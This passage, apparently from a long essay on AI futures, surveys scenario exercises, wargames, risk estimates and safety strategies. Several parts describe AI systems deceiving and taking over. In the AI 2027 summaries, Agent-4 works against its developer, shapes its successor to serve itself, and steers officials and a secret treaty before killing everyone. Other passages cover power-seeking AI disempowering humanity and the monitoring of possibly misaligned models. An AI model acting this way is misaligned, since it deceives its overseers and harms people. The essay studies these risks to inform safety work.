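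The argument's weakest point is the calculation's assumption that copies fail independently. If every copy shares a flaw, such as a misreading of the founders' intentions that appears only in circumstances the founders never imagined, voting will preserve it. The institution also needs AI that is reliably aligned with its goals, which nobody yet knows how to build, and either dominance over its rivals or an agreement among the major powers to create and protect it. Competition could prevent lock-in as long as no side was winning.

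The claim requires a very low annual risk of failure. For a regime to have even odds of lasting a million years, its risk of ending must be about 0.00007% a year, more than 4,000 times lower than the 0.3% ceiling for breakdown in old democracies. It is hard to be confident that the combined risk from all unforeseen causes is below 0.00007% a year. If those causes added up to one chance in 10,000 a year, the regime would have even odds of lasting about 7,000 years.

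Even if lock-in didn't last millions of years, it could still outlast any state that has existed, so the argument would still matter to people alive today. Lock-in could preserve something good, such as a constitution that protects minorities, but it would also preserve the founders' mistakes. If lock-in is possible, the political structures in place when superhuman AI arrives could matter far more than their past lifespans suggest, because whoever holds power then may be able to keep it.

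## Written scenarios and simulation games in which politics changes

Theories of political change usually cover one process at a time, such as a government's shrinking need for workers or a coup carried out with machines. But several processes would run at once, alongside elections and the reactions of rival countries. Scenario exercises help people think through these combinations. Writers or players set the starting conditions, then work out step by step what each government, company and AI system would do next.

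Scenario writers suppose that an event happens and ask what would follow, rather than forecasting how likely it is. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, recommend including futures that look unlikely or extreme. This makes sense for a defence ministry, which has to prepare for some events that it doesn't expect.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to combine a written scenario with simulation games in *AI 2027*. They aimed to predict events accurately, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. A story needs a single date for each event, and in theirs AI surpasses people in 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

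### The politics of *AI 2027*

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 China's leader begins to nationalise AI research, and a group of companies led by DeepCent is soon using almost half of the country's AI computing power. The US government still has only a defence contract with OpenBrain. In February 2027 the company shows officials a model that is nearly as good at hacking as the best people, and someone in the administration suggests nationalising OpenBrain. Advisers from the technology industry persuade the president to add security requirements to the contract instead. Chinese spies then steal the model. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

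Over the following months, the US government and OpenBrain become more closely linked without any new law. In May 2027, OpenBrain's staff need security clearances, and some who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs because officials fear they will become whistleblowers. By August, officials have plans to bomb Chinese data centres and to take over those of OpenBrain's American rivals. They would carry out the takeover under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. China proposes an arms control treaty without success.

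In October, someone leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. Congress sends out subpoenas and European leaders demand a pause. The White House responds by amending its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives.

A scenario like this can reveal an interaction between security and safety that people might miss if they studied the two separately. The clearances protect the model from spies, but they also remove some of the people most likely to report that it is dangerous. Outsiders learn about Agent-4 only because one person leaks the memo anyway.

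The story splits when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and a switch by two members would change the result. In the "race" ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue and humanity dies out, while in the "slowdown" ending it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and humanity survives.

In the race ending, China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders persuade the president to refuse because they are winning. Agent-4 has designed its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins the trust of most senior officials by giving them excellent advice. It could perhaps stage a coup but finds working through existing institutions safer. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems negotiate a peace treaty that secretly serves the AIs, and in 2030 their joint successor kills everyone. Until then the political offices still exist, but their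 holders nearly always do what the AI recommends.

In the slowdown ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of five rival companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. Members can read one another's conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for any of them to plot in secret. The committee gives both main parties equal access to AI for the 2028 election, and the vice president wins. Around 2030, AI systems help protesters overthrow the Chinese Communist Party, and many countries join a world government that the United States controls.

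Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that much of the present order keeps working. Newspapers publish leaks, Congress can investigate, and the 2028 election takes place on schedule. But Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain. The AI companies can legally merge only because their leaders agree not to sue. The stability premise therefore holds until superhuman AI arrives, but only if it requires the same institutions to exist and not to make the important decisions, since about ten people are making those by October 2027.

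Real American institutions have reacted sooner than those in *AI 2027*. The bill to ban superintelligence and the Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas came about a year before the story's congressional subpoenas. Neither is close to making a company switch off a model, but they are some evidence that the public and legislators will not stay uninformed for as long as they do in the story.

The two endings also deserve different weight. AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. It then wrote the slowdown ending to reach a better outcome, which it found harder. The fair election in 2028 may therefore have been included because that outcome required it. According to an appendix, the committee could plausibly either give up its power later or keep it. If it kept its power, it could probably do so indefinitely.

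### What Plan A requires of governments

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a different kind of scenario. *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, describes what the group thinks governments should do. In the story, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

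Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, gives a personal summary of the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The plan needs at least six political changes.

| When | Political change |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | The US president proposes joint regulation of AI, and China agrees |
| Once they agree | Each country lets the other's inspectors into its chip factories and data centres |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a shared limit on AI ability in step, and other countries join with little say |
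| From 2033 | The United States pays every citizen a dividend, which starts at $25,000 a year and reaches $1.6 million in 2035 |
| Mid-2030s | Both hold AI at the level of the best human minds, and confine AI-driven growth to zones that all parties monitor |
| About 2040 | Governments give AI final control over nuclear weapons and the power to block coups |

Some familiar structures survive these changes. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba still train the models. The US president and China's leader still run day-to-day policy in 2040, although AI can by then stop them from seizing more power or starting a nuclear war. Daniel Kokotajlo explained in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox that countries regulate AI themselves and check one another's compliance, so the plan needs no single world regulator.

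The writers assumed that the American government would be unusually wise, but tried to make every other country act in its own interest. They argue that China would agree because it shares the fear of losing control, and because a guaranteed tie is better than losing the race. Neither side has to trust the other. They estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with the hidden 1.5%.

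The zones are a response to unequal economic growth, a problem that a plan dealing only with computer chips would not address. Suppose AI made the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If they began at equal size, after ten years the American economy would be (2.5/2)¹⁰, or about nine times, as large as the Chinese one. China would have a strong reason to leave the agreement long before then, even if nobody had cheated on AI research.

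Plan A also has to last. Alexander points out that the United States and Russia kept their nuclear arms treaties going for a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The United States left the Iran deal after an ordinary change of president, and an agreement that begins by 2030 and runs to 2040 would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. If its annual risk of collapse were 3.6%, the rate for a typical constitution, it would have about a 70% chance of lasting ten years, though this figure is only illustrative. The stability premise allows governments to change in the normal way, but Plan A also needs each new president to keep the last one's promises.

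Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspections would not settle who gets what. Plan A offers China access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the front, and Washington would probably refuse those concessions. If the deal preserved a large American lead instead, Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold China down. This is a serious objection, because the reason given for China to accept a tie is also a reason for the leading country to reject one. Fear of losing control might still persuade both sides, but it would have to outweigh their rivalry for a decade.

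A reader who commented on AI Futures Project's announcement noticed a possible inconsistency in Plan A. American politicians come to believe that AI is extremely dangerous and that AI companies are too powerful, yet they leave those companies in private hands. The reader thinks that a simple promise to take the companies over would beat more complicated proposals in an election campaign. The group might reply that inspections and capability limits would make a takeover less urgent. But the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* includes a partial takeover under less public pressure, so the absence of one from Plan A needs an explanation. The group's list of open questions, *Additional research for Plan A*, includes American domestic governance.

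A detailed plan at least gives critics something specific to attack. The group doesn't expect governments to follow Plan A. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 Forecast Explained*, the writers give it a 3% to 15% chance. They consider "Plan D", in which the race continues, the most likely path, at 25% to 50%.

### Scenarios built from a few variables

A single detailed story can easily leave out the future that actually happens, so planners often choose a few important uncertainties and write a scenario for each of several combinations. *The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), takes this approach. Its main variables are whether automated research makes AI progress fast or leaves it gradual, and whether one dominant developer or several competing ones control the most advanced AI. Its five scenarios range from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion,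 and each has two endings.

In Plateau, the slowest scenario, politics could change a lot without superhuman AI. Progress stalls because developers run short of good data. In one ending, people get used to AI as an ordinary tool. In the other, a late breakthrough spreads to a model that anyone can download, and in December 2027 a research group removes its protections against misuse. Hackers then use it to overwhelm companies and local governments. The European Union turns its cybersecurity agency into a cross-border police force with emergency powers, and the United States, the EU and China ban the open release of large models. CFG expected AI progress in this scenario to have slowed further by late 2026, which the autumn's mathematics results contradict. These political changes could still happen, because they depend on a capable model escaping control, not on stalled progress.

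In Big AI, capable agents raise productivity but still need people to oversee them. A few companies come to dominate, and in the ending called "silicon blackmail" even governments cannot challenge them. Samuel Hammond similarly worries that private power will outgrow the state. Again, the scenario doesn't depend on superhuman AI.

The Canadian exercise concentrated on national security. On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, brought together about thirty people in Ottawa for a day. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The organisers varied how fast AI improves by 2030, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers have systems close to the most advanced AI.

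Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe five scenarios from the workshop. In "AI stall", systems stay at about today's level. In "precarious precipice", AI is advanced but not yet generally human-level, and society becomes vulnerable by depending on it. The other three involve superintelligence. In "hypercompetition", at least two controllable systems compete; in "hyperpower", one actor has the only controllable system; and in "rogue", nobody can control the systems. The main political dangers are a very fast war under hypercompetition and global tyranny under hyperpower.

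The table compares how far politics moves in each exercise.

| Scenario | Before superhuman AI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | The same institutions exist, but a small committee decides | AI controls both governments, then kills everyone |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | The president also merges the leading companies | The committee controls AI, and the Communist Party falls |
| Plan A | The United States and China inspect each other and limit AI together | People run policy, and AI guards against war and coups |
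| CFG, Plateau | Little changes, or governments take emergency powers | Does not arise |
| CFG, Big AI | Companies may escape government control | Does not arise |
| CIGI, hypercompetition | Not specified | Rivals may fight a very fast war |
| CIGI, hyperpower | Not specified | One country or group may rule the world |
| CIGI, rogue systems | Not specified | AI may destroy or displace human rule |

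AI causes almost all of this political change. CFG includes a trade war in its background story, but neither CFG nor CIGI made the survival of a major government one of its main variables. Nobody wrote a version in which, for example, the Communist Party splits in 2028 for reasons unrelated to AI. That is a large omission for a plan that runs to 2040, because history suggests that political breaks unrelated to AI have a real chance of occurring over fourteen years.

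The exercises are also not fully independent. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite *AI 2027* as an example of the genre, and CFG sought informal feedback from other AI scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. When several scenarios include the same race between the United States and China, the reason may be that their writers read one another's work.

### Games with human players

Simulation games involve players who don't know what the author wants to happen. The longest-running one about advanced AI is Intelligence Rising, which began in 2018 as a loose role-play exercise and gained fixed rules in 2019. Participants play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, while facilitators decide what their actions achieve. The organisers run it as training for present and future decision-makers. Between 2020 and 2024 they held 43 games, which took almost 200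 hours in total.

Races to build more powerful AI repeatedly made the simulated world less stable, and companies' interests repeatedly clashed with those of their governments. Players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to sustain them. Cyberattacks and unexpected crises also kept changing who was ahead.

The races are the least surprising result, because the designers made the game to simulate a race in which every team tries to develop "radically transformative AI". The agreements are more informative. Players chose to negotiate despite their competitive goals, which suggests that cooperation looks attractive even to people who are trying to win. The failures are harder to interpret, because players have only an afternoon to negotiate an inspection system, while real diplomats have years and large staffs.

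Referees can shape results even more directly. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American military exercise, a retired general playing the enemy sank much of the US fleet with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what the enemy could do, and the American side then won, so the final result was misleading on its own. Facilitators of AI games have similar power when they decide whether a safety measure works or a theft succeeds, and they have no superhuman AI to check their rulings against.

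Tabletop exercises helped to shape *AI 2027*, a story in which the state takeover of AI companies and late attention to safety are prominent. But the story doesn't include how often players in those exercises nationalised a company or ignored a warning. The organisers could test whether the rules cause such results by running the same game with different settings. For example, they could let half the groups see their rivals' research, or start some groups with an inspection treaty already in force. If players raced in every version, one particular rule would be less likely to explain their behaviour.

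Some exercises focus more on what to do now than on what rivals would do. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026) describes a workshop planned for 29 and 30 July in Washington for leaders from unions, industry and civil society. Participants would imagine living in two versions of 2030, one with slow AI progress and one with fast, and then work backwards to what they would need to start in 2026. If an action is useful in both versions, the group can support it without agreeing on how fast AI will improve.

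### Why a scenario cannot supply a probability

The share of simulation games that end in war reflects only the rules and the players, however often the game is repeated. If 30 of 43 games ended in war, that would not mean the real chance of war was 70%. Counting written scenarios doesn't give a real probability either. Combining CIGI's five speeds of progress with, say, two levels of control and three patterns of competition gives thirty possible scenarios. The organisers chose five because they showed neglected risks. Three of those five involve superintelligence by 2030, but that does not mean it has a 60% chance of happening.

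Each detail added to a political scenario makes it less probable but can make it feel more convincing. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. Those who read about a break following a Soviet invasion of Poland gave a higher probability than those who read about a break alone, although an invasion is only one of the ways a break could come about.

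A broad event can be much more likely than any one story about it. The exact vote in *AI 2027* will almost certainly never take place, but a small group could end up making the main decisions about AI in many other ways. To estimate the chance of that, forecasters would have to define the event and add up the probabilities of the different ways it could happen, including ones nobody has written down.

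## How safety conclusions change with the arrival date

Forecasters can estimate the chance of a broad event by breaking it into steps that many scenarios share. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses this method to estimate the risk that AI escapes human control by 2070 and causes an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. The estimate covers AI that makes plans, understands what it would gain from power over people, and outperforms the best people at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These criteria are less demanding than those for superhuman AI, so AI could meet them sooner.

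The table gives Carlsmith's probability for each step if all the earlier steps happen.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
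| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%.

### How the date changes the estimate

If such AI were certain to be feasible by 2070, Carlsmith's estimate would rise by only about half, to 7.9%. If the chance were 10%, it would fall by more than a factor of six, to 0.8%. People who already think arrival by 2070 is likely therefore have more to gain from studying the other five steps. Carlsmith's low and high guesses for all six steps give results from about 1% to about 40%.

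The 0.8% figure covers only the years to 2070, so it leaves out any danger after that. If someone gives feasibility by then a 10% chance because they expect the AI in 2090, most of the danger comes after the cut-off. Carlsmith notes that a later one would raise the estimate. To rule out the risk altogether, a sceptic would have to show that nobody will ever build such AI.

In May 2022 Carlsmith revised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Shorter timelines can't fully explain the change, since the original figures give only 7.9% even when feasibility is certain. Carlsmith must also have raised at least one other probability, or given more weight to catastrophes that don't follow the six steps.

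The other probabilities depend on the date too. Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty only 40% partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress on it. He also expected many "warning shots", smaller failures that would alert people before a trillion-dollar one. If the AI arrives in 2028, researchers will have had much less time, and governments will have had few failures to learn from. Suppose this raises the probabilities for alignment difficulty, trillion-dollar damage and disempowerment by a quarter each, to 50%, 81% and 50%. With feasibility certain, the product nearly doubles, from 7.9% to 15.4%. Together, these three modest changes raise the product more than moving feasibility from 65% to certainty does.

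Early arrival has some advantages, however. A misaligned system in 2028 would have few robots or automated factories to take over, so it would still need people to do physical work for it, whereas by 2060 it might not. Studying today's models also teaches researchers more about AI that is two years away than about AI that is forty years away. Losing time for research and correction seems to matter more than these advantages, but nobody has measured either effect. Extra years help only if people use them for that work. If AI arrives in 2060 after companies have neglected alignment for three decades, Carlsmith's 40% could still be too low.

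### An argument that needs only 2100

The philosopher Leonard Dung has defended a similar argument with a later deadline. Dung argues that by 2100 people will be able to build AI that could permanently disempower humanity, that someone will build it, and that someone will build a misaligned version. On this argument, the misaligned version will try to take power, because power is useful for almost any goal, and it will succeed. Its success follows from Dung's definitions, which count an AI as capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed when it tried.

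Dung chose 2100 as a compromise, because a later year would make the argument more plausible but an earlier one would make the conclusion more urgent. Dung points out that 2100 is further away than AI research is old, counting from the usual start date of 1956, and that the argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion. The argument would work equally well if superhuman AI arrived in 2030 or 2085. A war or economic collapse that halted technical progress would weaken the argument, and Dung tells readers to lower their confidence according to how likely they think such an event is.

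A longer period also gives more developers the chance to build a misaligned system, and Dung's argument requires only one such system. But if well-aligned AI arrived first and people used it for defence, a misaligned system that could have taken over an undefended world might fail, in which case it would not meet the definition of capable. The order in which aligned and misaligned AI arrive could then matter more than the year in which either arrives.

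### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

A company that builds AI has to choose safety methods without knowing how long it has before powerful AI arrives. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain how Google DeepMind makes this choice. They set out five assumptions and plan for AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

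| Assumption | Meaning | Consequence for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | Progress keeps coming from more computing power and data, and from better algorithms for learning and search | Researchers concentrate on making today's kind of training safe |
| No human ceiling | AI keeps improving after it matches the best people | People use AI to help them supervise AI |
| Uncertain timelines | The milestone could come by 2030 or much later | Safety measures must be ready to apply at short notice |
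| Possible acceleration | AI research done by AI could speed itself up | AI takes on a growing share of safety research |
| Approximate continuity | Abilities don't make large general jumps when computing power and research effort grow gradually | Developers test measures on each generation and prepare for the next few |

The assumption about timelines has the clearest effect. Shah and colleagues want an "anytime" approach, with measures that a company could add to its current training process whenever it had to. They leave out more basic research that might take many years to produce results, though they admit it could bring greater safety benefits. This choice is sensible for a company that might need the measures by 2030, but it would be a poor one for the whole field, because someone has to do the slower research in case AI takes longer.

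Shah and colleagues say that if current methods stalled, much of the planned research would lose its relevance, but assuming that the paradigm would continue would have done little harm, because dangerous AI would also be further away. If a new method replaced the current one, they say, many of the measures would no longer be suitable and Google DeepMind would have to rethink its approach. Superhuman AI could arrive late in either case. A long stall would cause few problems for the plan, but the plan would work badly if the stall ended because someone like Yann LeCun made a different kind of AI work.

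Continuity also offers less protection than it may seem to, because progress that is smooth relative to inputs can still be fast. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes roughly twenty months. If automated research made total inputs grow ten times as fast, that increase would take two months. Capabilities would still improve smoothly as inputs grew, but people would have a tenth of the time to notice and fix a fault. Shah and colleagues reply that AI would have to speed up safety work as well.

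They have reasonable evidence for continuity in the first sense. They searched for tasks on which a model's success rate had leapt from chance to over 90% in one step, and found only a few. In both examples they describe, that step involved around ten times as much training compute. Their evidence for acceleration is mixed. An explosion driven by labour alone requires software efficiency to double more than once for each doubling of research. An estimate for computer chess is 0.83 doublings. The median estimates for four other areas of software are above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin.

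Under the plan, developers first try to train an aligned model, then treat it as an untrustworthy insider, with restricted access and constant monitoring, in case the training failed. They can hand the model the work of aligning later models only if the training succeeded. Shah and colleagues call this handover bootstrapping. Monitoring may stop a misaligned model from doing severe harm, but it can't make the model do its best at alignment research, and people may struggle to tell whether its findings are sound. If AI arrives early and progress then speeds up, containment will not be enough, because people will soon need AI's help to align later models.

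### Plans for an early arrival

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked what AI companies would do if they believed that AI could replace their top researchers by 2027. Holden Karnofsky, in the 2022 nearcast, and others had published lists of sensible measures, but Hobbhahn found them insufficient for what was at stake. Hobbhahn wrote that models were becoming capable enough that "acting without a clear plan is irresponsible".

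Hobbhahn's own outline has two minimum requirements. The model must be secure against theft, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be secretly working against its developers. The outline also includes improvements to existing alignment methods, better oversight and more openness about safety plans. Almost all of this is work for AI companies, because Hobbhahn assumes that governments won't react in time. That assumption is plausible, but it leaves out what people could do to make governments react sooner.

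Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts more emphasis on stopping. A week after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Jurkovic gave a median date of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows down, and concluded that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or aggressive limits on development within six to twelve months. Jurkovic thinks most people without technical skills who work on AI safety are doing things that can't produce results by then. Jurkovic would have them press AI companies to slow down voluntarily or lobby California's government, and would consider lobbying in Washington worthwhile only after a major incident. Jurkovic wants technical researchers to measure AI progress and how companies use their computing power, so that a pause could be verified, and wants some to keep working on alignment in case no pause happens.

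This advice is good, but much less so if the date is wrong, and Jurkovic's own estimate has changed twice. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic's 2024 post, gave a median of 2027. In February 2026 Jurkovic changed it to the end of 2029, because AI had affected the world less in 2025 than expected, and in November changed it back to around the end of 2027. Updating wasn't a mistake, but a campaigner who switched to six-month projects whenever the date was early, and back to longer ones whenever it was late, would finish very few of them.

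### What a six-week delay buys

Anthropic has tried slowing down slightly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers anyone would need to copy it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

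AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep finding better algorithms during the delay, so the run starts later but makes better use of its computing power.

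Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day version as an experiment. The wait would have a larger effect because it would interrupt the feedback loop each time. According to Lifland, a wait of 60 to 90 days that started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small, would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is limited because staff can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

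Amodei had written earlier that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would provide about four months of that time. Lifland thinks even two years would be too little, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because that is far longer than the American lead over China, Lifland thinks it probably requires an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate, resuming slowly if China refused to take part. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Amodei and Lifland agree that powerful AI may be close but disagree about how hard it is to align, so a better forecast of its arrival would not settle their argument.

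The AI Futures estimate of two to three days doesn't capture the whole value of Anthropic's decision. Six weeks of better security could prevent a theft that would have given a rival the model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If those researchers solve a problem that would have taken three months longer without them, the gain in safety time is much bigger than the delay. Delaying a run also shows Anthropic's staff and investors that the company is able to do so.

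### Work for a later arrival

Training people is the simplest example of work that takes years to produce results. A student who begins a five-year doctorate in 2027 finishes in 2032. On Jurkovic's forecast, the student finishes about four years too late to help with the first superintelligence, but on the LEAP experts' median date for AGI, the student has eighteen years left for research. Setting up new regulators and treaties takes similarly long, as does research on whether any training method can guarantee a system's goals.

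In a 2014 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that some work to reduce existential risk should be done early and the rest later. People understand a danger better as it approaches, so research on its details is usually worth more later. Work that sets a field's direction, improves its methods or brings in new people is worth more early, because it benefits everyone who comes afterwards. Research in which each step depends on the last also has to start early, since extra staff at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord recommended putting more into direction, skills and growth over the following decade, and more into research on specific risks in the decades after that.

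Ord's decade ended in 2024. His principles now imply that anyone who expects superhuman AI within two or three years should favour direct work on the systems that companies are building, while someone who expects it in 2050 still has time for a second round of recruitment and basic research.

In *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov argues that long research projects can be worthwhile even if superhuman AI arrives early, because people could hand unfinished work to automated researchers once those exist. Even a very incomplete project could point them to something they would otherwise neglect. For example, a theory of how goals change during learning might take people twenty years, but a clear statement of the problem and a list of failed attempts could help automated researchers in 2028.

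This is a good reason to write such projects down clearly now, which takes little effort, but a weaker reason to spend most of the field's money on them. The automated researchers have to be aligned well enough to make a real effort at the work, and able to tell promising ideas from poor ones, which is where METR found models weakest. Someone also has to give them computing power when every company is in a hurry.

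### Dividing effort between early and late

People often argue that early arrival deserves most of the effort even if it is unlikely. Few people have prepared for it, so each additional person matters more, and anyone who expects a later date can postpone the work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions this argument. It recommends multiplying the probability of each arrival date by "leverage", the expected impact of a given strategy if AI arrives then. A person may have less leverage in an early scenario because there is too little time to change anything. In a later one, their money and experience have time to grow, but their contribution may matter less because many others may have joined the field.

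An invented example shows how the two quantities combine. Suppose an organisation can lower the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points by preparing only for early arrival, if AI arrives early, and by 2 points by preparing only for late arrival, if AI arrives late. Preparing for the wrong date achieves nothing. The benefit grows with the square root of effort, so a quarter of the effort produces half the benefit. The table shows the expected reduction in risk, in percentage points, for two probabilities of early arrival.

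| Share of effort on early arrival | Early arrival 50% likely | Early arrival 25% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 69% | 1.80 | 1.46 |
| 50% | 1.77 | 1.59 |
| 20% | 1.57 | 1.68 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.50 |

If early arrival is 50% likely, the best share to devote to it is 69%. If it is 25% likely, the best share is 20%. An even split comes close to the best result in both cases, whereas putting everything into early arrival loses more than half of the possible benefit in the 25% case. An organisation that is unsure of the odds should therefore worry more about avoiding either extreme than about finding the exact split.

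The result depends on diminishing returns. A campaign for a pause may achieve nothing until it is large enough to win, in which case splitting a small budget could waste all of it. The example also treats the two kinds of preparation as separate, but better security, incident reports and other measures that build resilience help whether superhuman AI arrives in 2028 or 2050. The field can split its effort in these proportions while each person specialises.

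How fast AI transforms the physical world may matter more than when AGI arrives. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect AGI soon but expect it to transform the physical world slowly. Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace those fields would then make each calendar year. If the answer is two, laws and institutions would have a long time to adjust even though AGI came early. If it is fifty, they would have almost no time, even if AGI came in 2050. An AI system could still take control before the physical world changed much, so people need basic safeguards early in either case.

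### Thorstad on risk that stays high

All of these plans aim to reduce risk in the next few years or decades. David Thorstad, who also disputes runaway self-improvement, has argued that such reductions are worth far less than people assume if the risk stays high afterwards. If each later century is as dangerous as this one, humanity probably won't survive long enough to have the vast future that leads many advocates to value preventing extinction this century so highly.

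In Thorstad's simplest model, the risk of extinction per century, r, and the value of a century that humanity survives, v, are both constant. Surviving this century is then worth v/r, which includes the century itself and everything that may follow it. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so it is worth f × r × v/r, or fv, which does not depend on r. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth exactly one century, whether that risk is 20% or 2%. A higher risk does not make reducing it by a given fraction more valuable in this model, because it also shortens the expected future that the reduction would save.

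The conclusion changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after it. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about a thousand more, so removing the 20% risk adds about two hundred centuries in expectation. Advocates who claim that reducing this century's risk has astronomical value therefore need a reason to expect the risk to fall far and stay low.

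Some people think superhuman AI gives us reason to expect risk to fall to a low level and stay there. Aligned AI might prevent wars, engineered diseases and the construction of dangerous AI, and according to the lock-in argument, such protection could last. If so, the dangerous period would end when superhuman AI arrived, and aligning it would matter enormously whether it came in 2028 or 2090. Thorstad is sceptical that risk will fall this far. Each new generation of AI might bring its own danger of misalignment or misuse, and people who handled the first one safely could still fail with the tenth.

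Safety work is still worthwhile under Thorstad's argument, because one century of human life is very valuable by ordinary standards and people alive today have their own reasons to avoid dying in a catastrophe. But the argument affects which work deserves priority. Delaying a dangerous system by a month, with no other benefit, gains only that month. A method that keeps every later generation of AI aligned would lower r for as long as people used it, so even a small chance of finding one could be more valuable than a guaranteed month's delay.

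## How safety conclusions change when political structures change

A method that keeps AI aligned would work for whoever controls the AI, so its value depends partly on who that is. Holden Karnofsky's nearcast sets that problem aside by placing its fictional AI company, Magma, in a world with politics like today's. Changing one political fact at a time makes it easier to see which safety recommendations depend on those politics.

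Alignment research, testing and security are mostly technical, so they are useful to anyone who wants a reliable system. Liability, national licensing and treaties work only if someone outside Magma can make it comply, and company commitments work only if managers are free to keep them.

| Change | Still useful | Loses its footing |
|---|---|---|
| The government takes Magma over | Alignment research, testing, security | Company commitments, liability, licensing |
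| A war begins | Security, and hurried alignment research and testing | Treaties with the enemy, company commitments |
| Regulators can no longer enforce rules | Alignment research, testing, some security, liability | Licensing, and treaties that rely on it |
| An international body holds the leading system | Alignment research, testing, security, the founding treaty | Company commitments, liability, separate national licences |
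| A small group gains exclusive control | Alignment research and security, for the group's benefit | Everything that outsiders enforce |

### Altering the nearcast

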